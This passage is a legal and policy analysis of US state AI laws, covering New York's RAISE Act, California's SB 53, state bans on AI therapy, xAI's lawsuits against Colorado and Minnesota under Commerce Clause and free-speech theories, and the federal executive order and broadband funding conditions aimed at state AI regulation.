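In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current filing, and one that does not file owes $1,000 a day. This registration rule looks more like a barrier, but *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, gives the office no grounds for refusing a filing, whereas Georgia could refuse Lucid a dealer's licence. The developer names its owners and contacts, pays its share and is added to the list. The officials belong to the Department of Financial Services, whereas in Louisiana Tesla's rivals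 sat on the commission that investigated it.

The laws also differ in who asked for them. Car dealers lobbied for bans on direct sales, and alcohol wholesalers defend the three-tier system in court. The California Legislature's *SB 53* floor analysis names three sponsors, all advocacy groups: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. AI companies mostly worked to make the laws milder. Hochul proposed scaling back the RAISE Act after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. The amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, as Morrison Foerster reported, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a repeat violation $3 million instead of $30 million. An industry would be unlikely to lobby for weaker fines under a law that protected it.

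### The case that they still might

Compliance has a fixed cost, which takes a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue. If staff, auditors and state fees came to $5 million a year, an invented figure, that would be 1% of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $500 million and 0.025% for one with $20 billion. A $1 million fine would also be forty times as large a share of revenue for the first company as for the second.

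That disadvantage applies only among large developers, and a company joins that group only once it has half a billion dollars in sales. The actual cost is harder to establish, because the critics' usual evidence mostly concerns other laws. The International Center for Law & Economics, the think tank that estimated the cost of car dealers, argues in *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* that compliance costs are multiplying, but it gives no figure for frontier developers. Most of its examples, such as Colorado's AI Act, are laws on automated decisions in hiring, lending and housing, which apply to far more businesses. ITIF's estimate of around $100 billion a year, discussed in the previous section, is for privacy laws.

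The statutes suggest that compliance costs are small for the leading companies. Legislators in California and New York found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and a company may put the required release information in the "system card" it would have published anyway. A new company would have to write these documents for the first time. It could draw on its rivals' public frameworks, but it would also have to hire people who understand the risks, and so far there are few of them.

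The think tank's stronger argument is that the RAISE Act would make developers depend on a few qualified auditors, which could slow the release of models and let the auditors overcharge. It was describing an earlier bill, and the law as amended has no audit clause. The argument now applies to Illinois, where it is partly right. The auditor must employ or contract with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and many of them work for the developers. But Illinois does not require an audit before a model is released, so a developer that could not find an auditor in time could keep selling its models, though it would risk a fine.

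New York's new proposal for state-licensed auditors deserves more suspicion. Licensing would let the state require auditors to be competent, but it could also let the first few audit firms help write the requirements for later ones, much as funeral directors did with the rules on casket sales. A limit on computing power could also favour existing developers if it restricted new training but let the leaders keep selling models they had already trained. Legislators have not settled the details that would determine whether it does.

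Large developers have a mixed record on these laws, though critics most often cite their support for some of them. In 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that Newsom vetoed. Anthropic won amendments to the bill and then told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they followed federal or European ones. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. After the signing, OpenAI welcomed the act's path to harmony with federal rules and Meta called the act a positive step.

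Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, said SB 53 included some thoughtful provisions for start-ups, but warned that state rules on how companies develop AI could drive out start-ups and entrench the biggest firms. The firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have also funded a political group that in late 2025 set out to defeat Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the state Assembly, in his campaign for Congress. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in both start-ups and OpenAI, so its warning may not reflect only the interests of small competitors.

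Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to support the law, because it had already published a framework and the law would make its rivals do the same. This would give it an advantage over other large developers but have little effect on start-ups below the revenue threshold. The company would also have supported the law if it honestly believed the risks were serious, and nothing in the public record shows which motive it had. Stronger evidence of incumbent protection would be a large developer asking a state to lower the thresholds so that the law covered its smaller rivals. The amendments to the RAISE Act instead narrowed the class of large developers.

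### AI laws that reserve work for people

Some other state AI laws look much more like dealer laws. In August 2025 Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and, with the client's consent, notes. They may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions. The maximum fine is $10,000 per violation. A company with an AI therapist is therefore in roughly the position of a carmaker without dealers, since it can reach customers only through licensed therapists, even though its product was designed to work without them.

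Nevada passed a similar law, AB 406, two months earlier. It bars companies from offering AI systems specifically programmed to provide mental health care, or claiming that their systems can provide it. It also bars public schools from using AI to do the work of counsellors and psychologists. California's AB 489, also from 2025, is milder. It prohibits AI systems from implying that they hold a health care licence, but doesn't reserve health care work for licence holders.

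The sponsors cite safety as their reason. The Illinois bill's sponsor, Representative Bob Morgan, pointed to chatbots that had posed as therapists and given dangerous advice to people in crisis. The state's licensing department said patients should have qualified professionals rather than programs that assemble answers from the internet. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members the law protects from competition, supported the bill.

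The safety reason is much stronger here than it was for caskets or cars. Therapist training is relevant to providing therapy in a way that embalming training is not to selling caskets, and a bad response to a suicidal person can be fatal. But the Illinois law offers no way to prove a system safe, so it would shut out even a company whose product did as well as human therapists in a clinical trial. Nevada's wording may also ban products designed for therapy while still allowing general chatbots that people confide in, because those are not "specifically programmed" for therapy.

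Proposals for other professions followed. A New York Senate bill, S7263, proposed to make chatbot operators liable when their systems give advice that would count as unlicensed practice of law, medicine or certain other professions if a person gave it. Operators could not have avoided liability by telling users they were talking to a machine. Legislators presented the bill as protection against bad advice. But such a rule treats a professional as the alternative to the chatbot, and many people who ask a chatbot about an eviction notice can't afford a lawyer and would otherwise have asked nobody.

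Driving is the field where workers' jobs and public safety are hardest to separate. California's legislature voted in 2023 and again in 2024 to require a trained human in self-driving heavy lorries. The Teamsters, who represent many lorry drivers, campaigned for both bills, openly citing jobs as well as crashes. Governor Newsom vetoed both, saying in 2023 that the state's motor vehicle department already had the authority to regulate the lorries. In New York, where driving rules have long been based on having a human driver, Governor Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City. Taxi drivers and transport unions objected, and she withdrew the proposal in February because it lacked support in the legislature. New York's rules, like Michigan's ban after 2014, now keep out a kind of company that did not exist when legislators first wrote them.

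## Court challenges to state AI laws

Lucid's appeal in Texas left out two constitutional arguments that suit AI companies much better than carmakers. One is that a state law burdens interstate commerce too heavily, even if it treats local and outside firms alike. The other is that a law compels or restricts a company's speech. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made both arguments in April 2026 when it sued Colorado over a law on automated decisions. Colorado repealed the law five weeks later, before any judge had ruled on either argument.

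### Neutral laws that are costly elsewhere

The test for state laws that treat in-state and out-of-state businesses alike comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970). The U.S. Supreme Court held that such a law, if it affects interstate commerce only incidentally, stands unless its burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Bruce Church grew cantaloupes at Parker, Arizona, and sent them loose to nearby Blythe, California, for packing. An Arizona official ordered the company to pack them in Arizona so that buyers would know which state had grown them. That would have cost about $200,000, for a crop worth $700,000. The Court ruled for the company. It accepted that Arizona had a legitimate interest in protecting its growers' reputation, but held that this did not justify making the company pay for a packing plant it didn't need.

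The wording favours the states. A law survives if its burden and benefits look about equal, because the burden has to be clearly excessive. "Putative" benefits are those a state can plausibly expect, even if they have not yet occurred.

Judges had also developed a rule against extraterritorial regulation, meaning a state's control of business beyond its borders. The main cases were about alcohol prices. New York required distillers to charge New York wholesalers no more than the lowest price they charged anywhere in the country that month. After filing its New York price, a distiller could not cut its price in Ohio without New York's approval. The Supreme Court struck down that law in 1986 and a Connecticut law on beer prices in 1989. Lawyers came to cite these cases for a much wider rule, that a state law is invalid if in practice it controls what people do in other states.

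The pork industry argued for the wider rule in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California's Proposition 12 bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork but raise hardly any pigs, so farmers in states such as Iowa paid nearly all the cost of new barns. According to *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, the producers argued that the law put substantial new costs on businesses outside California, and that these costs outweighed the benefits to Californians. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments.

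The justices were unanimous on extraterritoriality. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the Court had struck down the alcohol-price laws because they discriminated in favour of local buyers or sellers, and that the Constitution contains no separate rule against state laws that have effects elsewhere, as a great many do. In a footnote, he left open a possible narrow exception for laws that directly regulate deals made elsewhere by people who have "no connection" to the state.

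On balancing, the justices divided over whether the burden was substantial and whether judges were able to weigh it.

| Justices | Did the producers allege a substantial burden? | Could judges weigh it against the benefits? |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes |
| Barrett | Yes | No |
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, five justices thought the law's burden on interstate commerce was substantial, and six thought judges could weigh that burden against the law's benefits. The pork producers lost because only four justices thought both. The other three justices doubted that judges could do the weighing because there is no common unit for comparing pork prices with the suffering of pigs. Denning (2023), an article on the case with the same title, quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's earlier complaint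 that such balancing is like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

The balancing test therefore survives, but a challenger has to meet two requirements set by different groups of justices. It is also unclear how far a state may go in excluding goods because it disapproves of how they were made elsewhere. The law firm Venable concluded in *Could Texas Ban the Sale of Union-Made Goods?* (2023) that no majority of the Court had agreed on an answer to the title question.

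### New York's frontier law as a worked example

New York's RAISE Act mostly affects companies based in other states. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) against Colorado, xAI listed itself, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the major companies that sell AI to businesses. All four have their headquarters in California. Suppose one of them, with annual revenue of $20 billion, sues New York when the act takes effect in January 2027.

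The company might start by pointing out that nearly every firm with duties under New York's act is based outside the state. *Exxon* is a good answer, because Maryland's petrol law also burdened only outsiders and survived. New York's act classifies companies by computing power and revenue, not location, so a developer in Buffalo that crossed both thresholds would have the same duties as one in San Francisco.

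*Granholm* would help the company only if New York gave its own businesses an easier route. The act doesn't seem to do that, but a later one might. New York's legislators are considering audits by state-licensed auditors. If they licensed only auditors with an office in the state, the rule would resemble New York's old requirement that out-of-state wineries have a warehouse there. The state would then have to prove that no even-handed rule would achieve its purpose, and it couldn't rely on the Twenty-first Amendment for a more lenient test.

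The company could also argue that New York is regulating work done in California. After *Ross* this argument is weak for a company that sells its models to New Yorkers, since it plainly has a connection to the state. The provision most open to this challenge requires a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks of in-house models. Iowa pork was sold in California, but a model used only in its developer's offices may never reach a customer anywhere. New York could reply that a cyberattack by a model that had escaped its developer's control could cross state lines, and that the company only has to submit a document. That reply is probably enough against a company that already does business in New York, but it would be much less convincing against one that sold nothing there.

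Under the remaining test, from *Pike*, the developer would have to prove that the act burdens interstate commerce as a whole, not just its own business. The pork producers estimated that Proposition 12 would raise farmers' costs by 9.2%, and four justices still found no substantial burden, relying on *Exxon*'s point that the Commerce Clause does not protect particular firms. The hypothetical $5 million annual cost used earlier would be 0.025% of the developer's revenue.

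Even that overstates the cost of New York's law, because the company already has to write a framework for California. New York adds a registration, a fee, four summaries a year and a faster deadline for reporting incidents. If these cost ten companies $500,000 each, the total would be $5 million. The act would repay that if it cut the annual chance of an incident causing $1 billion of damage by half a percentage point, and the company would have to show that the act falls far short of this. Nobody knows how much reporting to the state changes such odds, so Scalia's complaint would apply with some force. The uncertainty hurts the challenger, who has the burden of proof.

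The company could reply that the overlap with California reduces the benefit of New York's law as well as its burden, since New York would mostly receive copies of what California already has. A judge might also count only the harm that New Yorkers would avoid. In the federal courts that cover Colorado, for example, judges ask whether a state could do as well with less effect on commerce. New York could accept California's filings, though it would have to give up its 72-hour deadline or persuade California to adopt it. These are reasonable points about policy, but they would rarely show that the burden is clearly excessive, and New York would probably win.

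Justice Brett Kavanaugh offered a more ambitious theory in *Ross*. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant Commerce Clause*, he noted that California has a large share of the pork market but little of the production, and suggested that other clauses of the Constitution might limit such states. New York is in a similar position with frontier AI. But no other justice joined his opinion, and the Privileges and Immunities Clause, one of those he named, does not protect corporations.

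### Whether AI needs a single national rule

Advocates of preemption say this way of counting misses the real burden of many states legislating at once. xAI argued that AI resembles the internet, railways and highways, which need "a cohesive national scheme of regulation". It took the phrase from a 1999 decision in which the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Colorado, ruled against a New Mexico law on putting material harmful to children online. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, welcomed xAI's suit and said that Colorado was creating "a fractured regulatory morass". Even *Exxon* left room for this argument in rare cases.

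In *Federalism & Algorithms*, the law professor David Rubenstein gives the best-developed reply to these challenges. He argues that most state AI rules fall within the ordinary power to protect residents, and that "nothing in the Constitution requires regulatory efficiency or private economic gain". Only existing federal law can preempt state law. Rubenstein also argues that Americans disagree about what AI policy should achieve, and that differing state laws often reflect that disagreement accurately. He does not assume that the states will regulate well.

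Rubenstein's claim about silence needs a qualification, because the dormant Commerce Clause limits states when Congress has not acted. It covers discrimination against interstate commerce and clearly excessive burdens on it, but not mere inefficiency. The 1999 decision is also a poor fit for frontier safety laws. Website owners at that time could not easily tell where their readers were, so one state's criminal law threatened what everyone could read. By contrast, a developer's report to New York does not affect its users in Ohio.

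The argument for uniformity is stronger when a state regulates what a model does. If Colorado and Texas required different answers to the same question, a company would have to run two versions of its model or give the whole country one state's answers. Colorado's first AI law came closer to this kind of rule than any of the frontier laws do.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, applied to "high-risk" AI systems, those that were a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", publish how they did so, and tell the attorney general within ninety days if they discovered that a system had probably caused it. Businesses that used the systems had to run risk-management programmes and assess the systems' impact. A violation could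 cost $20,000. The law's definition of discrimination covered unequal effects on a group as well as unequal treatment, but it exempted the use of AI to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law with stated reservations, and in August 2025 the attorney general, Philip Weiser, called it "really problematic". Legislators met in a special session that month but only postponed the law, to 30 June 2026. News From The States' *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* noted that xAI approvingly quoted Polis and five other leading Democrats, including Weiser, whom it was suing.

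xAI filed its suit on 9 April 2026 with six claims. Two were about speech. xAI argued that the duty to prevent discrimination would force it to change the answers of Grok, its AI model, to suit the state's views on race, and that the disclosure rules would make it take a side in a live scholarly dispute about what counts as bias. A third claim was that the law was too vague, since it did not define terms such as "reasonable care" or "historical discrimination".

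Two more claims relied on the Commerce Clause. The first was that the law reached conduct outside Colorado, because it protected Colorado residents wherever they were. xAI gave the example of a health company with no Colorado offices that uses Grok in a decision about a Coloradan visiting one of its clinics elsewhere. This is a better extraterritoriality argument than New York's developers could make, because everything in the example happens outside the state. The Eighth Circuit had accepted a similar argument in 2022 against a Minnesota law that a bullion trader could break without making any sales in Minnesota. Still, xAI has many users in Colorado, and the footnote in *Ross* is about people with no connection to the state. The second claim, under *Pike*, was that xAI would have to change Grok nationwide for a speculative benefit, because legislators had made no findings that AI systems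 were discriminating and other laws already banned discrimination.

xAI's last claim was equal protection, the one on which Lucid and Tesla lost. The carmakers faced rational-basis review because the bans sorted businesses by how they sold cars. Judges are far stricter about laws that sort people by race. They require the state to prove that such a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and xAI argued that the diversity exemption was a law of that sort.

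The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side on 24 April. Its statement, Justice Department (2026), relied on equal protection, although some press reports said the department also made xAI's speech argument. The department argued that the law pressured businesses to adjust their systems by race and sex to even out results, while excusing discrimination meant to advance diversity. The judge allowed the intervention the same day. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join an equal protection case about race, sex or certain other traits if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. The department couldn't use this provision against a reporting law for AI developers, because such a law doesn't classify anyone by race or sex.

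The Justice Department's intervention in xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado AI Act was the administration's first court action against a state AI law. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* suggested that it might begin an effort to preempt such laws through litigation, after attempts in Congress had failed. The next section covers the task force that the president had ordered the department to set up for this purpose.

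On the day of the intervention, xAI, the department and Weiser jointly asked for a pause, and a magistrate judge granted it on 27 April. xAI planned to request a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends a law while a case continues. The magistrate judge's order barred Weiser from enforcing Colorado's SB 24-205, or any replacement passed in that session, for violations up to fourteen days after a ruling on that request.

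### What Colorado's legislators put in its place

Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May. The old law never applied to anyone, and the new one takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Colorado's replacement AI law drops the duty to guard against algorithmic discrimination, the yearly impact assessments and the risk-management programmes, according to Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*. A business must now tell people when it uses an automated system in an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the business has thirty days to explain the system's role. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially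 reasonable". Developers mainly have to give their business customers instructions and a description of known risks. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company sixty days to fix a problem.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also excludes a general chatbot if its terms of use forbid such decisions and nobody markets or intends it for them. xAI could therefore exempt the consumer version of Grok by adding a sentence to its terms. xAI would still have duties when it sells Grok to companies for screening job applicants or deciding on loans. It told the court that this business was growing rapidly.

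The table shows how much of xAI's case the rewrite removed.

| xAI's claim | Objection to the 2024 law | Position under the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, on preventing discrimination | Forces xAI to change Grok's answers | Duty repealed |
| Speech, on disclosures | Forces xAI to state views on bias | Developers describe uses, data and known risks |
| Extraterritoriality | Covers Coloradans anywhere | Developers owe documents only to firms doing business in Colorado |
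| *Pike* balancing | Nationwide changes for speculative gains | Much lower cost to developers |
| Vagueness | Key terms undefined | Those terms gone, but new ones need rules |
| Equal protection | Exempts discrimination for diversity | Exemption repealed |

The Justice Department lost its only ground for a challenge when the exemption ended. xAI could still challenge the disclosure requirements, but it would need to file a new complaint because its existing one challenges a law that no longer exists.

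xAI's deadline to decide is unclear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives the deadline under the court's order as 11 June, four weeks after the new law. But the order refers to the "final adoption of rulemaking", and Colorado was still consulting on draft rules in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) expected the final rules only shortly before 1 January. If Weiser adopted them on 20 December, xAI would have until 17 January. The docket supports the later deadline. As of 16 November, its only entry since April was a lawyer's withdrawal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The case is still open, the pause still holds, and no judge has ruled on the merits of any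 of the six claims.

The new law leaves some of the patchwork that xAI complained about. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. If a large employer's recruiters study each applicant's computer-generated score and then make up their own minds, the system probably falls outside California's rules because a person makes the decision, but Colorado's rules cover it if the score affects the result. The employer can obey both states' rules, but it can't use the same test to decide whether each state's rules cover its system. Crenshaw complained that Colorado had published no estimate of what its rules would cost businesses. Anyone bringing a *Pike* claim would have to produce one.

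### Comparison with the carmakers

xAI got much of what it wanted from legislators without winning in court, as Tesla did in several states. But Tesla usually came away with an exemption for itself, and the rule stayed in place for everyone else. Colorado loosened its rule for every developer, so xAI's competitors gained as much from the suit as xAI did.

Car dealers fought to keep their bans and had to agree before most exemptions could pass. In Colorado, by contrast, the governor who signed the first law, the official in charge of enforcing it and eventually its sponsor all wanted something milder. The sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News (2026), "It was pretty aggressive."

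The lawsuit therefore deserves less credit than it might seem to. In March, before xAI sued, Polis published a plan to replace bias audits and detailed mitigation plans with notices to consumers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). A co-sponsor of the 2024 law told the same reporters that Colorado's legislators usually left complex bills until the end of the session. The suit may have made another postponement, like the one in 2025, less attractive. The threat of Rivian's ballot initiative in Washington State similarly gave legislators a reason to finish negotiating a deal.

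### Speech claims

The First Amendment played little part in the car cases because a ban on direct sales regulates a transaction. Some states also limit what a carmaker's staff may say, as New Jersey did when it stopped Tesla's gallery staff from discussing prices. Such limits exist to enforce the ban, however, and Tesla wanted to remove the ban itself. The carmakers' suit over Washington State's rule on discussing prices is closer to a speech case, but winning it would not let Ford sell cars directly to customers.

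AI companies are better placed to challenge state laws because their models produce text and images, so a state that regulates the output may be regulating speech. Safety laws also work largely by requiring companies to publish information. Judges often apply the same strict test to laws that single out speech by its content, or dictate what someone must say, as they do to laws that classify by race. The main exception comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, which lets a state require purely factual and uncontroversial information in commercial speech. xAI argued that statements about algorithmic bias were neither factual nor uncontroversial, and were not advertising.

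Frontier developers could try the same argument against California's SB 53. Their best precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, sided with X against a law that required social media companies to report how they handled hate speech and other contested categories of content. They could also argue, as xAI did in its complaint, that a state has little need to compel companies to disclose information they already publish. The major developers were publishing such information before SB 53.

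California would answer that developers could stop a voluntary practice, and that some of their reports had been inconsistent. It could also say that whether a company tests its model's ability to help make biological weapons is a fact about a product, closer to a food label than to an opinion about hate speech. That seems the better view of most of SB 53. Developers also write their own frameworks, so the state is not making them express its views. California would have the most trouble defending any requirement to judge how likely a catastrophe is, because experts disagree about that at least as much as about bias.

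xAI has attacked a more factual kind of disclosure as well. California's AB 2013 requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to post a summary of the data they used for training. xAI sued in federal court in California in late 2025, as Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, recounts. It argued that the law compels speech, and also that it is vague and takes the company's trade secrets without payment. The speech argument looks weaker here than in Colorado, since a list of data sources expresses no opinion. The argument about trade secrets is the more interesting one, because a competitor could learn something from the list.

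Laws that restrict what people make with AI are more vulnerable to court challenges. In August 2025 a federal judge in Sacramento struck down two California laws on election deepfakes (realistic fakes of candidates or officials). He held that a federal statute protecting online platforms preempted one law, and that the other violated the First Amendment by restricting more political speech than necessary.

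The challenge to Minnesota's "nudification" ban shows that a plausible speech claim can fail for practical reasons. The state banned technology that adds realistic intimate parts to a picture of a person, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI argued that the law restricted speech based on its content and was too broad. Some people with no sympathy for such tools agreed, including Mike Masnick, who thought the law was not narrowly tailored (*Judge To xAI*, Techdirt, 2026).

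xAI sued over Minnesota's law on 27 July 2026, five days before it took effect and nearly three months after its signing. A federal judge refused an emergency order on 31 July, saying the delay suggested the harm was not immediate. On 4 September the court also refused a preliminary injunction, because of the delay and because xAI had not shown irreparable harm. It did not discuss whether the speech claim was likely to succeed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. In Colorado, xAI had sued 82 days before that state's law was due to take effect, and the attorney general did not want to defend it. Minnesota's attorney general opposed xAI at every step. His office announced that the law remains in effect, and xAI appealed the same day.

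## Executive orders and agency action against state AI laws

A company like xAI can sue only over laws that affect it, one state at a time. On 11 December 2025, five months after the Senate refused to stop states from regulating AI, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to have the whole federal government oppose state AI laws.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal officials, and it doesn't override state law by itself. Preemption requires a federal law, which a president can't pass alone. Judges have let a few orders displace state law, but only where Congress had given the president power over the subject, which it hasn't done for state AI laws. In 2014 an adviser to President Obama told Tesla's petitioners that overriding the dealer laws would take an act of Congress. Trump conceded nearly as much about AI when he wrote in his order that his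 administration "must act with the Congress" to get a national standard (Federal Register, 2025). So if New York fines a developer in 2027 for reporting an incident late, the developer won't be able to use the order as a defence.

Acting alone, a president can only direct how officials use the powers they already have. The table lists the main instructions in Trump's order.

| Instruction | Power it relies on | Due | Latest position reported |
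|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general to set up a task force to sue states | The government's ability to go to court | 10 January 2026 | Created 9 January; the department has joined one suit |
| Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws | A statute on telecommunications policy | 11 March 2026 | Unpublished in late April |
| Commerce to deny some broadband money to listed states | The 2021 infrastructure act | 11 March 2026 | No decision by the end of June |
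| All agencies to consider similar terms for other grants | Each grant's own statute | None | No sign of withheld money by June |
| FCC to consider a national reporting standard | None that the order names | 90 days after the list | Waiting for the list in late April |
| FTC to explain when its law overrides state AI laws | The federal ban on deceptive business practices | 11 March 2026 | Proposed in July |
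| White House advisers to draft a law for Congress | The president's right to recommend laws | None | Framework published 20 March |

### The task force

The attorney general met the first deadline a day early. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a short memo to all staff, gave the task force the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. The attorney general or a deputy chairs the task force, and its members include lawyers from the Civil Division and the Solicitor General's office. They may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason.

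The federal government can sue a state, and in 2012 it persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down three parts of an Arizona immigration law. But that law conflicted with detailed federal immigration statutes, and Congress has written nothing comparable on frontier AI. The Commerce Clause argument is no easier for the Justice Department to win than for a company. Trump complained in the order that state laws reach beyond state borders, but since *Ross* that has not been enough to defeat a state law.

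The department's only known court action against a state AI law came in April, when it joined xAI's suit against Colorado. It argued equal protection rather than either of the two arguments that the order spells out. Two months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported no indication that the White House had carried out its threat to go to court. That overlooks Colorado, though the department had not started a case of its own. In November the department created another AI task force, which will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

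A federal lawsuit can delay a state law even if the suit fails. In 2018 California passed a net-neutrality law, which bars internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The Justice Department sued within hours, and California agreed not to enforce the law while a related case went on. The department dropped its suit in 2021, after a change of president, without having won a ruling against the law. By then, enforcement had been delayed for more than two years. A frontier AI developer might find a similar delay worthwhile.

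### The list of onerous laws

Trump's executive order told the Commerce Department to list state laws that conflict with the order's policy, a single sentence calling for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Nobody had written that framework, so officials had no text to compare state laws with. The list must include laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws whose disclosure rules may violate the Constitution. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not regulate a model's answers, so if they were listed, it would probably be for their disclosure rules or because officials found them too burdensome.

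The list would have no legal force. The law firm Baker Botts explains in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* that only a court can stop a state from enforcing its law, a process that could take months or years, and advises companies to keep complying. But other parts of the order depend on the list. The Commerce Department needs it to identify which states should lose broadband money, and the FCC's 90-day period starts only when the list is published.

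*Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026) reported on 24 April that the Commerce Department had neither finished nor announced the list, six weeks after it was due. A White House official promised more progress in the weeks and months ahead. At the end of June, a Commerce official told Congress that the review was still not complete.

### The broadband money

In 2021 Congress created a $42 billion programme to extend broadband to places without it. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) runs it. In 2025 the agency told states to favour the cheapest technology, which left about $21 billion unspent on building networks. Trump wanted NTIA to deny this money to any state on the list, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

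How far the federal government can use funding conditions to discourage state AI laws depends largely on *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had told the transport secretary to withhold 5% of federal highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, argued that the Twenty-first Amendment left the drinking age to the states. The Supreme Court upheld the condition without deciding whether Congress could have set a national drinking age directly, because South Dakota was free to turn the money down. A condition must serve the general welfare, be clear enough that a state knows what it is agreeing to, relate to the purpose of the money, and not require anything unconstitutional. It also can't put so much pressure on a state that the state has no real choice.

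The AI condition would have trouble meeting the clarity requirement. Congress wrote the drinking-age condition, but it put nothing about AI in the infrastructure act. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat who is co-sponsoring a bill to repeal the order, made this point to NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, at a hearing on 30 June, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026) had already written to complain that Congress "clearly identified eligible uses" for the leftover money. If they are right, NTIA may have no power to add a condition at all, however clearly it words one.

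The link to the programme's purpose is also weak. In *Dole*, highway money and the drinking age were clearly connected because young people were driving to states where they could drink and crashing on the way home. Roth told Matsui that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship", and the order requires NTIA to explain how differing state AI laws threaten to undermine broadband projects. It would be hard to show that a 72-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents slows the laying of cable in rural Illinois. The states' argument that the condition puts too much pressure on them is less certain. They would lose all of their leftover money, compared with 5% of highway money in *Dole*, but many would still have the networks that the rest of the grant paid for.

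There is also a procedural obstacle. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that NTIA's 2025 changes fell under a law requiring agencies to submit new rules to Congress, according to the law firm Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA’s BEAD ‘Benefit of the Bargain’ Rule* (2025). Cooley thought the AI condition would add to the legal risk.

NTIA has repeatedly put off the question. In early March, Roth delayed the notice to review the many comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In June she told Matsui that there was "no final decision" on AI laws. On 3 September NTIA published a notice that directs part of the money to homes and businesses the programme had missed, and left other uses for later guidance. According to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon,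 NTIA Says* (2026), the process allows up to 97 days to settle the lists of homes, 90 for bidding and 90 for federal approval. If every step took the maximum time, it would end in early June 2027.

The threat may also shrink while states wait, because some of the money could go to connecting missed homes. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated that this could cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, leaving $11.7 billion to $15.4 billion. An NTIA slide deck suggested about half as many missed homes as his highest estimate, so more money might be left.

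As of June, NTIA had approved final building plans for every state except California and Illinois, two of the three with frontier AI laws, though Illinois's was then a bill awaiting the governor's signature. Nobody has produced evidence that the order caused the delays. Nanette Barragán, a California Democrat, raised them at the hearing and suspected bias against Democratic states rather than punishment for AI laws. Roth denied that she had been told to slow California down.

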